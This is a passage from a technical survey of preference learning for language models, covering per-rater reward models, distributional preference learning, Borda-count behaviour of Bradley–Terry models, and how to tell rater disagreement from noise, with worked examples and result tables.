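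Ivey and colleagues also ran a harder test with real raters, using POPQUORN, a dataset in which people of known gender, age, race and education rated texts for politeness and offensiveness. They grouped the raters by each of these four traits in turn, ran NUTMEG on each grouping, and trained text classifiers with one output per group. They then checked how closely the predictions matched the answers of other people from the same group. For politeness, the classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels did better than those trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw answers. For offensiveness, the researchers found no significant differences.

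They suggest that opinions about offensiveness in this dataset don't follow demographic lines. In the examples, they found encouraging messages that some raters may call offensive because of the swearing, and unkind messages that others may excuse as sarcasm. Raters who differ over sarcasm may agree about what is offensive but disagree about what the writer meant, which would make their disagreement informational.

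NUTMEG's results also depend heavily on how the analyst groups the raters. Suppose the analyst sorts the ten raters by gender, and two of the three dissenters are among five women and the third is among five men. The dissenters are then a minority in both groups, and NUTMEG treats their answers on the 40 contested pairs as careless. If the analyst instead sorts by occupation and the three are pharmacists, the same answers become a second set of true labels. But if the three are skimmers who all choose the longer reply, and the analyst puts them in their own group, NUTMEG classifies them as attentive too. Its "true label" for a group is whatever the group's members reliably answer, for whatever reason. Ivey and colleagues mention that an analyst could instead cluster raters who answer alike, but they did not test this.

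### A set of weights for each rater

Fitting a model to each rater removes the need to choose groups, but most raters supply very little data. In PRISM, a dataset of people judging replies in their own conversations with language models, the average person has only 5.7 conversations (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*). That is far too few to train a reward model from scratch, so researchers fit most of the model to all raters together and describe each rater with a few numbers.

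One way to do this is reward factorization. The model learns several scoring functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, which everyone shares, and gives each rater a weight for each function:

rⱼ(reply) = wⱼ₁ × φ₁(reply) + wⱼ₂ × φ₂(reply) + …

Suppose φ₁ rewards brevity and φ₂ rewards thoroughness. Reply A beats reply B by 3 points on φ₁ but loses by 2 points on φ₂. For a rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A's advantage is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2, so this rater picks A 88.1% of the time. For a rater with the weights reversed, A's advantage is −1, so that rater picks A 26.9% of the time. Training fits the functions and the weights together to everyone's choices. For a new rater, the functions stay fixed and only the weights need estimating.

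In practice the functions are unlabeled. A function that seems to reward brevity is only a pattern that helped predict choices, and someone has to work out afterwards what it measures.

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, describes a rater with a latent variable z, a short list of numbers that the data do not record. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) gives its choice formula as

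P(A over B | z) = σ( r(A, z) − r(B, z) )

An encoder network reads some of a rater's past choices and estimates a range for z, and the reward model uses z to predict the rater's other choices. Training requires knowing which choices came from the same person, and it can fail when each person has made few choices. Lee and colleagues note that VPL is prone to "posterior collapse", where the encoder returns almost the same z for everyone, so the reward model behaves like a pooled one.

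A mixture model assumes a small number of rater types, each with its own scores, and infers each rater's type from their choices. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) groups mixtures with factorized rewards and latent-variable models because all three rely on a low-dimensional description of the rater. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also assumes a population of types and studies whether a model can infer a new person's reward function from a few choices.

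Suppose 40% of the coffee drinkers prefer iced coffee and choose it over hot 90% of the time, while the other 60% prefer hot and choose iced 10% of the time. After one iced choice, the chance that a person prefers iced is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or 86%. After two, it is 0.324 / (0.324 + 0.006), or 98%. The second calculation requires records that link both choices to the same person. Without that link, the analyst sees only that people choose iced coffee 42% of the time, which would also be true if everyone were nearly indifferent. Dumoulin and colleagues separated their two simulated coffee drinkers without knowing who made each choice, by using comparisons across the whole range of temperatures, but the same approach failed on their language model. A later section covers how much unlinked choices can reveal about a population's mix of preferences.

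### Predicting the choices of new raters

Two methods from 2026 try to make better use of a few choices from each rater. Lee and colleagues' variational reward factorization (VRF) turns each of a rater's past choices into an estimate of the rater's tastes, with a variance that measures its uncertainty. It then averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. For example, an estimate of 1 with variance 0.5 and an estimate of −0.5 with variance 2 combine into 0.7 with variance 0.4. VRF compares the combined estimate with typical preference styles learned from all raters, and gives more weight to the scoring functions of closer styles.

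VRF also moves its predictions toward 50% when a rater's weights are spread over functions that conflict. In the example above, a rater with equal weights would have a gap of 0.5, and the ordinary formula would give a 62.2% chance of picking A. VRF divides the gap by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² measures how much the functions differ on the pair. Here s² is 6.25, which lowers the prediction to 56.7%.

The second method, from *One Adapts to Any* (2026), learns a good set of starting weights. Every rater begins with these same weights, and the method adjusts them by one training step on a few of that rater's choices. It then tests the adjusted weights on the rater's other choices and changes the starting weights and the shared functions so that the single step works better next time.

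The table below gives the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly for raters who were not in the training data. The pooled model gives each reply one score. PAL represents each rater as a blend of prototype raters, and LoRe is an earlier form of reward factorization. TL;DR consists of choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The two studies started from different language models, so only figures within a column are comparable.

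| Model | PRISM (Lee and colleagues) | TL;DR (Lee and colleagues) | PersonalLLM (Lee and colleagues) | PRISM (*One Adapts to Any*) | TL;DR (*One Adapts to Any*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 60.2 | 60.4 | 90.5 | 64.2 | 68.2 |
| VPL | 58.8 | 56.7 | 86.9 | 64.0 | 67.9 |
| PAL | 60.8 | 60.6 | 89.3 | 61.4 | 66.7 |
| LoRe | 59.7 | 61.0 | 88.6 | 63.1 | 68.8 |
| The study's own method | 61.6 | 62.4 | 95.1 | 64.9 | 69.5 |

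On data from real people, the new methods beat the pooled model by only 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points. The older methods often do worse than the pooled model, and VPL does worse in every column. The largest gain, 4.6 points, is on PersonalLLM, whose raters are simulated. Each simulated rater is a weighted blend of existing reward models, which is close to the form VRF assumes for real people's preferences.

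On PRISM, VRF's predicted probabilities were off by 2.7 points on average, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model. A developer deciding how far to trust a prediction about a new user would probably value this improvement more than the extra 1.4 points of accuracy.

Separate models may improve accuracy only slightly even when people want different things. A handful of choices may be too few to learn what a person wants, or people may choose too inconsistently to predict. Even a perfect model of a rater would predict only 73.1% of that rater's choices if every pair had a gap of 1.

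It is also unclear how to treat raters whom the models predict badly. For the worst-predicted tenth of new raters in PRISM, the method in *One Adapts to Any* was right only 37.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of unusual tastes, because each rater has only a few test choices and some will fall below 50% by luck. *One Adapts to Any* describes such raters as having "unique or inconsistent feedback" and gives them more weight in training, which raised accuracy by 0.7 points for the worst tenth and 0.4 for new raters overall. RE-PO, from the previous section, instead gives less weight to labels that its model finds unlikely. More weight makes sense for a rater with rare tastes and less for a careless one, but both methods set weights by how badly the model predicts the labels, which could have either cause.

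VRF's measure of uncertainty is ambiguous in a similar way. Lee and colleagues compare two people who had each made ten choices. One person's choices fell mostly into two styles and the other's were spread over five, so VRF's uncertainty was higher for the second. That person may like variety or want different styles for different questions, but clicking at random would produce much the same spread.

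### Consistency and strength of preference

Could a model avoid this ambiguity by giving each rater a consistency parameter as well? Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe models that do this while assuming that everyone shares the same scores:

Pⱼ(A over B) = σ( βⱼ × (r(A) − r(B)) )

In such a model, raters' choices on the same pairs show how consistent each rater is relative to the others. If one rater picks A over B 88.1% of the time and another does so 73.1% of the time, β times the gap between A and B is 2 for the first rater and 1 for the second. The gap is the same for both, so the first rater's β must be twice the second's.

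This reasoning fails once each rater also has their own scores. A rater with β = 2 and a gap of 0.5 picks A 73.1% of the time, and so does a rater with β = 0.5 and a gap of 2. The first chooses carefully but cares little about the difference between the replies, while the second cares a lot but chooses erratically. More comparisons don't help, because the choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the gap, which stays the same if all of a rater's scores are doubled and β is halved.

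We can still make some comparisons within one rater. If the product of β and preference strength is 2 on one pair and 1 on another, that rater's preference is twice as strong on the first, provided β is the same for both. But Liu, Shi and Sun point out that a person can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and not on others. If β changes from medical questions to jokes, we can't tell from the choices whether a rater cares more about good medical advice or merely judges it more carefully.

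This matters when a developer combines raters' scores. Suppose one rater picks A over B 88.1% of the time and another picks B over A 73.1% of the time. If both raters are equally consistent, with β = 1, the first gains 2 from A and the second loses 1, so A has the higher total. If β is 4 for the first rater and 0.5 for the second, the first gains only 0.5 from A and the second loses 2, so B has the higher total. Both cases predict the same choices, so a developer who adds up fitted scores is making an assumption about the raters' consistency that no number of these comparisons can check.

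Lee and colleagues' factorization requires each rater's weights to add up to 1 and has no β, so an erratic rater can look like one with mixed tastes. Suppose a rater weights brevity at 0.8 and thoroughness at 0.2 but has β = 0.5. For the pair of replies in the earlier example, β times the gap is 0.5 × 2 = 1. A more consistent rater with β = 1 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gets the same product, so both raters pick A 73.1% of the time.

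An analyst could add β to the model and look at pairs where both functions favor the same reply. If A is better by 2 on both, the consistent rater picks it 88.1% of the time and the erratic rater 73.1%. But this distinguishes the two raters only because the weights must add up to 1, which assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall. Without that rule, the erratic rater's choices could equally come from a consistent rater with weights of 0.4 and 0.1, who has the same tastes but cares half as much.

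### Beliefs inside the weights

A rater's weights can also reflect what the rater believes. In the choice equation from the first section, the gap depends on both rater j's beliefs Eⱼ and the values in Uⱼ. A model that gives each rater a personal score fits only the gap as a whole, so a belief that affects many of a rater's choices looks the same as a taste.

Liu, Shi and Sun's running example from PRISM shows how this could happen. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One reply gives only the name Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018. The rater preferred the other reply, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. Someone who thought Zuma was still president might choose the first reply, even if they cared just as much about accuracy. A factorized model could fit that choice by assigning this person a higher weight on brevity or a lower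 weight on caution. The rater's actual choice also has several possible explanations, because the second reply is longer and more careful as well as correct.

A long-held false belief affects a person's choices whenever it is relevant, so collecting more choices only reduces the uncertainty in the model's learned weights. If someone wrongly believes that a common vaccine is dangerous, a model fitted to their choices will learn to score warnings about the vaccine highly. A personalized assistant trained on those scores would then give them such warnings, even though they may want accurate medical advice as much as anyone else.

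### Raters who write their own prompts

In datasets like PRISM, people also choose what to ask. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) use causal inference to analyze the consequences. Their variable C stands for anything about the user that matters, such as their expertise or goal. If C affects both the prompts people write and the replies they prefer, it is a confounder, a common cause that can make two things look directly related when they aren't.

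In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get replies full of jargon, and tend to like such replies because of their profession. Other users rarely ask these questions. A model trained on everyone's choices may learn that jargon suits niche medical questions in general, although its data only support this for the experts who ask them. A layperson who asks the same question might want a different kind of reply.

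The natural fix is to give the model C as an input. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar identify two conditions this requires. The first is that once C is known, nothing else affects both the prompts and the preferences. The second, which they call overlap, is that every kind of user has some chance of seeing every relevant kind of prompt and reply. If laypeople never see niche medical questions, the data contain nothing about how they would judge the answers.

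Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The two groups worked with very different prompts. Other researchers had already added synthetic labels for each pair of responses under the other goal, which let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar control how closely the goal matched the type of prompt. They trained three reward models, all with access to the rater's goal. The basic model took the goal as one more input. The second had a shared core and a separate output for each goal. The third, which they call adversarial, also had a penalty on information in the core that would reveal the goal, so that the core couldn't use the type of prompt as a stand-in.

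The table shows accuracy on new pairs. A usual pair has the prompt type that goes with the rater's goal, and a swapped pair has the other type.

| Training pairs where prompt type matches goal | Basic: usual | Basic: swapped | Separate outputs: usual | Separate outputs: swapped | Adversarial: usual | Adversarial: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9 | 60.0 | 66.0 | 62.9 | 66.3 | 63.7 |
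| 90% | 64.2 | 55.9 | 67.9 | 56.3 | 68.4 | 58.9 |
| 100% | 64.1 | 54.9 | 67.9 | 53.8 | 68.4 | 53.5 |

As the match gets closer, accuracy rises on usual pairs and falls on swapped ones. A developer who tested only on usual pairs would think the models were improving. The adversarial model helps when some mixed examples remain, but at a 100% match all three models are only slightly better than guessing on swapped pairs. The accuracy figures for PRISM come from the equivalent of usual pairs, since each person judged replies in their own conversations. They show how well a model predicts people's choices on their own questions, but are weak evidence of how those people would judge answers to someone else's.

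Real users would probably be harder to model than the raters in the experiment, because the researchers gave the models each rater's goal. In practice, C usually isn't recorded, so VPL or reward factorization would have to infer it from the same choices that it confounds.

Features of the replies can be hard to separate too. If the truthful replies a rater sees nearly always follow instructions as well, it is hard to tell from the rater's choices which quality matters more to them. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a rater who gives truthfulness a weight of ¼ and instruction-following a weight of ¾. They varied how strongly the two features were correlated in the training pairs, then tested a Bradley–Terry model on pairs where one reply was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy on these pairs was 64.5% when the features were uncorrelated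 in training and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. On ordinary pairs, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts and replies to raters at random. Doctors and laypeople would then judge the same answers to the same niche questions, and a model could learn how their choices differ. Those choices still wouldn't show whether doctors pick the answer with more jargon because they can see that it is correct or because they prefer that style for medical writing.

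## What does distributional preference learning measure?

Most of the models in the previous section require records of which choices came from the same person, and many datasets lack them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proposed a method that works without them. Its reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single one. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that something missing from the data affects how people judge the reply.

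### Hidden context

The missing factor is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call *hidden context*: anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. In their formal definition, the utility u of a reply depends on the reply and on a variable z that the reward model doesn't receive. The chance that a rater picks A over B is then

P(A over B) = the average over z of O(A, B, z)

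where O is 1 if u(A, z) is greater than u(B, z), 0 if it is smaller, and ½ if the two are equal.

Once z is fixed, nothing but a tie is left to chance, so z has to account for nearly all the variation in people's choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues list four things it can stand for:

- Raters may take into account facts that the model lacks, such as the day of the week.
- Developers may combine data collected for different purposes, such as the helpfulness and harmlessness judgements in HH-RLHF.
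- Raters may want different things, in which case z is the rater's identity.
- Raters may judge erratically, in which case z is a random error that changes each reply's utility for one judgement.

The choice equation in the first section represents noise (βⱼ), beliefs (Eⱼ) and preferences (Uⱼ) separately. Siththaranjan and colleagues put all three into z. This lets them prove results that hold whatever the cause of the disagreement, but for the same reason their method can't identify the cause.

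### Why ordinary reward models count wins

The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else.

Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from a reply that mentions the grant, while the 20% with low incomes gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 units. But only 20% of the students choose the reply that mentions it, so a Bradley–Terry model scores that reply 1.39 points lower and training steers the chatbot away from it. The scores would be the same if the low-income students gained 1,000 units each.

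With only two replies, the majority's choice always gets the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more than two, the model ranks replies by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first even though most people rank blue first.

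The theorem follows from the Bradley–Terry loss, which is lowest when the model's predicted total of wins for each reply equals the total in the data. The model predicts fewer total wins for the lower-scored of two replies, because it gives that reply a lower chance of beating any third reply and a less than even chance of beating the other. A reply with more wins in the data must therefore have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each reply any score, and none of these conditions holds exactly in practice.

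Another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that a fitted Bradley–Terry model can contradict both the majority preference and the average utility. Reply A has a utility of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. Reply B has a utility of 3 for 90% of raters, including everyone who likes A, and 1 for the rest. Reply C has a utility of 2 for everyone. A has the highest average utility, at 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. But B beats C 90% of the time, so B wins 65% of its comparisons overall and A wins only 60%. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores put B 1.17 points above C and A 1.03 points above C. The model therefore predicts that A beats B 46.4% of the time and C 73.6% of the time. Both true figures are 60%, so each prediction is wrong, although the two predictions add up to the correct total of 120%.

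Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the colour example, the three people who like blue best could pretend to prefer green to red. Blue would then come first, winning 6 comparisons to green's 5 and red's 4.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks replies by average utility if the hidden context acts like random error with the same distribution for every reply, as careless mistakes might. The Pell Grant information doesn't meet this condition, because some students value it far more than an ordinary reply.

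### Comparisons cannot in general recover the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can, in general, recover average utility from the same data. Suppose everyone values reply A at 0. In one population, half the raters value reply B at 3 and the other half at −1, so B's average is 1 and it is better than A. In a second population, the two halves value B at 1 and −3, so its average is −1 and it is worse than A. Raters in both populations choose B half the time. Any algorithm that uses only their choices must rank the two replies the same way for both populations, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

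Papers differ on whether developers should want the average. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) takes it as the target and cites a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that adding up individual utilities follows from a few assumptions about rational choice and equal treatment. Siththaranjan and colleagues think that averaging would serve low-income students better in the Pell Grant case, but warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be "quite dangerous".

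The theorem also relies on raters who never waver. If people choose less consistently when they care less, their choices contain some information about how much they care. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) derives a limit on the harm for raters who each follow a Bradley–Terry model with consistency β, with utilities on a fixed scale. The best option's average utility is then at most

(β/2 × (1 + e⁻ᵝ) / (1 − e⁻ᵝ))²

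times that of the Borda winner. This is 1.17 when β is 1 and 25 when β is 10. As raters become perfectly consistent, the limit grows without bound, so in this one respect erratic raters are more informative than consistent ones.

### A distribution for each reply

Siththaranjan and colleagues' response is to estimate how much a reply's utility varies with the hidden context. Their method, distributional preference learning (DPL), comes in two forms. In the mean-and-variance form, the network gives each reply an average utility μ and a standard deviation σ, and treats the utility as normally distributed. To predict a choice, it assumes that each reply's utility is a separate random draw from its distribution, and that the higher draw wins:

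P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

Here Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a number. If A's average is 1 point higher and both variances are 0.5, the square root is 1 and A wins with probability Φ(1), or 84.1%. The training loss for each comparison is −log of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.17 if the rater chose A and 1.84 if B.

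The categorical form uses a fixed set of evenly spaced utility values, ten in the experiments, instead of assuming a normal distribution. For each reply, the network assigns a probability to every value. The chance that A wins is the total probability of the pairs of values in which A's is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. The loss is again −log of the probability given to the rater's choice.

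Raters don't report a spread, so the network infers it from how much a reply's win rate depends on its opponent. Suppose a reply has an average of 0 and meets a weak opponent with an average of −2 and a strong one with an average of 2, each with a variance of 0.5. If the reply's own variance is 0.5, it beats the weak opponent 97.7% of the time and the strong one 2.3% of the time. If its variance is 15.5, the figures are 69.1% and 30.9%. A reply that sometimes loses to poor replies and sometimes beats good ones therefore gets a wide spread.

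The scale of the spread is arbitrary, however. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the predictions unchanged. A variance of 0.5 therefore means nothing by itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a whole dataset with a ratio that doesn't have this problem:

r² = variance of μ across replies / (variance of μ across replies + average of σ²)

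If the replies' average utilities have a variance of 3 and a typical reply's utility has a variance of 1, r² is 0.75. Differences between replies then account for three quarters of the variation in utility, and hidden context accounts for the rest.

### Two tests

The first test used synthetic data in which each option was a number a between 0 and 1, and a coin flip served as the hidden context. Options below 0.8 had a utility of a whatever the coin showed. Options from 0.8 upward had a utility of 2a on heads and 0 on tails, which averages to a. An ideal ranking by average utility would therefore rise steadily with a.

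The ordinary model followed the Borda count instead. For example, option 0.9 has a higher average utility than option 0.7, but it wins only 50% of its comparisons on average, while option 0.7 wins 80%. DPL gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8, the ones the coin affected.

The second test used HH-RLHF and the language model Llama-2-7B. Each goal in the original data has its own type of prompt, and the reward models learned to score replies according to the prompt type, so the goal was hardly hidden. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite goal. When GPT-3.5 judged by the same goal as the original rater, it agreed with that rater 63% of the time. The table gives r² for models trained on each kind of label separately and on both together.

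| Training data | Mean-and-variance DPL | Categorical DPL |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

For both forms, r² is lowest on the combined data, where the conflict between the two goals is hidden. Jailbreak prompts are designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. With replies scored by the average of their distribution, the categorical model rated the harmful reply higher on 32.1% of these prompts. Using the 1st percentile instead reduced this to 13.4%, without making the model less accurate about helpfulness.

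These results show that DPL can detect a conflict that researchers deliberately built into the data. A single r² value from a dataset whose history is unknown is harder to interpret. The categorical model's r² for harmlessness alone is 0.53, the same as the mean-and-variance model's for the combined data, so r² depends heavily on the form of the model. The researchers added a term to the categorical model's loss to stabilise training, and this may explain part of the difference because the term rewards wider distributions. r² also depends on the replies. If a developer collects pairs that are closer in quality, the averages vary less and r² falls, even if raters disagree no more about any particular reply.

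### What the fitted spread means

An average gap of 1 with variances of 0.5 predicts that raters pick A 84.1% of the time. At least three populations would match this prediction:

- Every rater wavers, and each picks A 84.1% of the time.
- 84.1% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B, because they want different things.
- All raters want the same thing, but 84.1% of them believe that the drug A recommends is safe and the others believe it is harmful.

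In the general formula in *Judging with Confidence*, the population's preference is the average of the individual raters' choice probabilities. That average is 84.1% both when every rater wavers with a probability of 0.841 and when the raters are split, so that 84.1% have a probability of 1 and the rest have 0. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that only the average can be estimated if the data are anonymous and each rater judges the pair once.

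DPL's spread therefore measures how unpredictable choices are, given only the replies. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that the spread represents hidden context, which they define to include irrationality, missing information and diverse values. They distinguish it from uncertainty due to limited data, since it would remain with unlimited comparisons. But a developer who wants to act on a wide spread needs to know its cause, because carelessness, tastes and beliefs need different remedies.

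Scoring replies by the low end of their distribution penalizes a wide spread regardless of its cause. This is reasonable if the spread comes from a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, because a cautious developer would want to avoid replies that do badly on either. It is less reasonable if the spread comes from a reply mentioning a real side effect that only the pharmacists among the raters know about, because the reply then loses points for correct information.

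Evidence from real datasets suggests that a wide spread can have many causes, and a single variance can't distinguish between them. Zhang and colleagues, whose work the first section described, sorted diverging pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by ten causes in four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. Of the style causes other than verbosity, formatting played a part in 20% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%, and complexity in 10% of both. Safety concerns played a part in 16% of pairs in MultiPref but in none in HelpSteer2. In another 20% of MultiPref's pairs, both replies refused the request and the raters disagreed about which refusal was better.

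The spread can still help a developer find prompts to examine. Zhang and colleagues used a distributional model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges other models' replies, and then read the 50 most divisive ones. In 21 of them the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and in 8 the task was underspecified. WildBench's judge preferred the complying reply in all 21, which suggests that the benchmark penalises models for cautious refusals. The researchers had to read the prompts to learn what the disagreement was about, because the distributional model only identified which prompts were divisive. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend using DPL in much the same way.

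### One rater judges both replies

DPL's prediction formula draws the utilities of A and B independently, as if different people had judged them. But the same rater judges both, and whatever affects that rater's view of A often affects their view of B.

Suppose replies A and B are both formal, and B also contains a spelling mistake. Half the raters like formality and value the replies at 3 and 2. The other half dislike it and value them at −3 and −4. Every rater picks A. But if the values were drawn independently from these distributions, A would win only 75% of the time, because a quarter of the draws pair a low value for A with a high value for B. To fit the choices on this pair, the model must make the spreads small compared with the gap between the averages, which hides how much raters disagree about formality. Fitting the choices between a formal and an informal reply requires wide spreads,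 so no single spread per reply fits both kinds of pair.

For normally distributed utilities, the remedy is to include a correlation ρ between the two replies. The variance of the difference is then

σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2 × ρ × σ(A) × σ(B)

If two replies' scores each have a variance of 2 and their correlation is 0.75, the difference between the scores has a variance of 1. It is also 1 if each score has a variance of 0.5 and they are uncorrelated. In both cases, an average gap of 1 gives a predicted choice rate of 84.1%, so we can't tell from the choice rate on one pair whether the replies are mildly divisive or very divisive in the same way.

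Zhang and colleagues trained a model of this kind, setting ρ to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. They also used how strongly raters said they preferred a response. If the two utilities differ by less than 0.5, the model predicts a tie; from 0.5 to 1.5 it predicts a slight preference, and above 1.5 a significant one. If the difference has a mean of 1 in A's favor and a variance of 1, the model predicts that 24% of raters call a tie, 38% slightly prefer A, 31% significantly prefer A, and 7% prefer B. The fixed cut-offs also fix the scale of the utilities, since doubling every utility would change the predicted shares.

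The table compares this model with others on held-out pairs. Accuracy is the percentage of raters' choices that the model predicted correctly. Detection is the chance that the model rates a pair with sharply diverging preferences as more divisive than a pair on which raters agreed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last model predicts how many raters would give a reply each score from 1 to 5, which is possible only for HelpSteer2 because its raters scored each reply separately.

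| Model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3 | 0.458 | 68.3 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8 | 0.438 | 67.8 | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 53.3 | 0.549 | 57.4 | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, Zhang and colleagues' loss | 66.4 | 0.615 | 68.4 | 0.582 |
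| Distribution over scores of 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9 | 0.648 |

The Bradley–Terry models couldn't detect diverging preferences, even when trained on every rater's label. Zhang and colleagues' model detected them without becoming less accurate. The original DPL loss detected some divergence but predicted choices poorly. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' test, however, it was as accurate on helpfulness as an ordinary model (68.4% against 68.2%).

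Zhang and colleagues changed the labels and the loss at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the correlation. The share of ties is also a crude measure of correlation. In the formality example, the two replies' utilities are perfectly correlated, yet no rater would call a tie. The model trained on separate scores detected divergence best. Those scores record how much raters differ about a single reply, so the model doesn't have to infer this from comparisons. Even so, 0.648 is modest, and it measures only whether the raters differed. Each rater judged a pair once, so the test can't distinguish a momentary slip from a lasting difference in taste.

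### Later distributional models

Several models from 2025 and 2026 try to improve on the shape, scale or independence of DPL's distributions.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, focus on the shape of the score distribution. A normal distribution has one peak, so it can't represent the ratings of a reply that half the raters love and half hate, and a categorical distribution is only as precise as its list of values. Their model uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. It starts from a random number and removes noise in small steps, guided by the prompt and the reply, to produce a score. Repeated runs produce a distribution of scores that can have any number of peaks. Wang and colleagues compared these distributions with repeated human ratings and found more peaks where people disagreed more.

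Two peaks can come from the scores used in training rather than from two groups of raters. Comparisons contain no scores to train on, so in the version trained on comparisons, Wang and colleagues assign artificial scores of 0.5 to chosen replies and −0.5 to rejected ones. If replies of a certain kind win 70% of the time, 70% of their training scores are 0.5 and 30% are −0.5. This could lead the model to learn two peaks even if every rater were wavering.

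Fang and colleagues set the scale with two yes-or-no labels per reply, which they call anchors. They show that these are enough to determine the average and spread of the reply's utility. Each label records whether that utility is above a threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a reply is above the first with probability 84.1% and above the second with probability 50%. The only normal distribution that fits both figures has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The averages and spreads that their models learned were strongly correlated without anchors and less correlated with them. The strong correlation suggests that the models without anchors hadn't separated quality from disagreement.

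Anchors also improved accuracy. On the benchmark RewardBench, models trained on HelpSteer3 scored 79.4% with a Bradley–Terry loss, 78.7% with a mean-and-variance loss, and 83.8% when the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplied anchors. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the scores were 60.9%, 60.3% and 61.4%. But a capable judge's labels add information about which replies are good, so the gains may have little to do with fixing the scale. The source of the anchors also affects what the spread means, because a single judge gives each reply one score, which contains no information about how human raters differ.

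*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a categorical distribution and interprets its width both as the model's uncertainty and as disagreement between raters. More data would reduce the model's uncertainty but wouldn't make raters agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues intended DPL to measure only the disagreement, but a distribution fitted to a finite dataset may reflect both.

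*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) avoids independent draws by learning a set of reward functions. Each function scores every reply, so the same function always scores both replies in a pair. The method trains the set so that, on each pair, the share of functions that score A higher matches the share of raters who chose A. In the formality example, half the functions could give formal replies higher scores and half could give informal ones higher scores, while all of them could still lower the score for the spelling mistake. The method doesn't need a record of who made each choice.

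Each function in the set behaves like a rater whose choices never change. If 84.1% of raters choose A, about 84 out of 100 functions will always score A higher, and the other 16 will always score B higher. This is accurate if the raters have stable preferences that differ. But if every rater's choice varies from one occasion to the next, those 16 functions represent a firm preference for B that no rater holds.

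## Can comparisons alone tell lasting disagreement from momentary noise?

Suppose 100 people each judge the same pair of replies once, and 50 of them choose A. They may all be wavering, or they may be split into two groups with firm, opposite preferences. They may also have no preference and have clicked on a reply only because the website required an answer. Saravanan and colleagues worked out which explanations are consistent with such data and what further data would rule them out.

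### What a forced choice leaves out

In their model, a rater looking at a pair prefers A, prefers B, or has a "non-binary" response, such as a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare the two replies. Each rater has a stable chance of each response, and two numbers summarise these chances:

m = P(prefers A) − P(prefers B)

a = P(non-binary response)

A rater who prefers A 70% of the time, prefers B 20% of the time and otherwise has no preference has m = 0.5 and a = 0.1. Someone who always prefers A has m = 1, and someone who always prefers B has m = −1. Three numbers then describe the whole population's response to the pair:

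- μ is the average of m, and it gives the direction in which the population leans.
- τ is the variance of m between raters, and it measures persistent disagreement. It is 0 if every rater has the same m, and 1 if half the raters always prefer A and half always prefer B.
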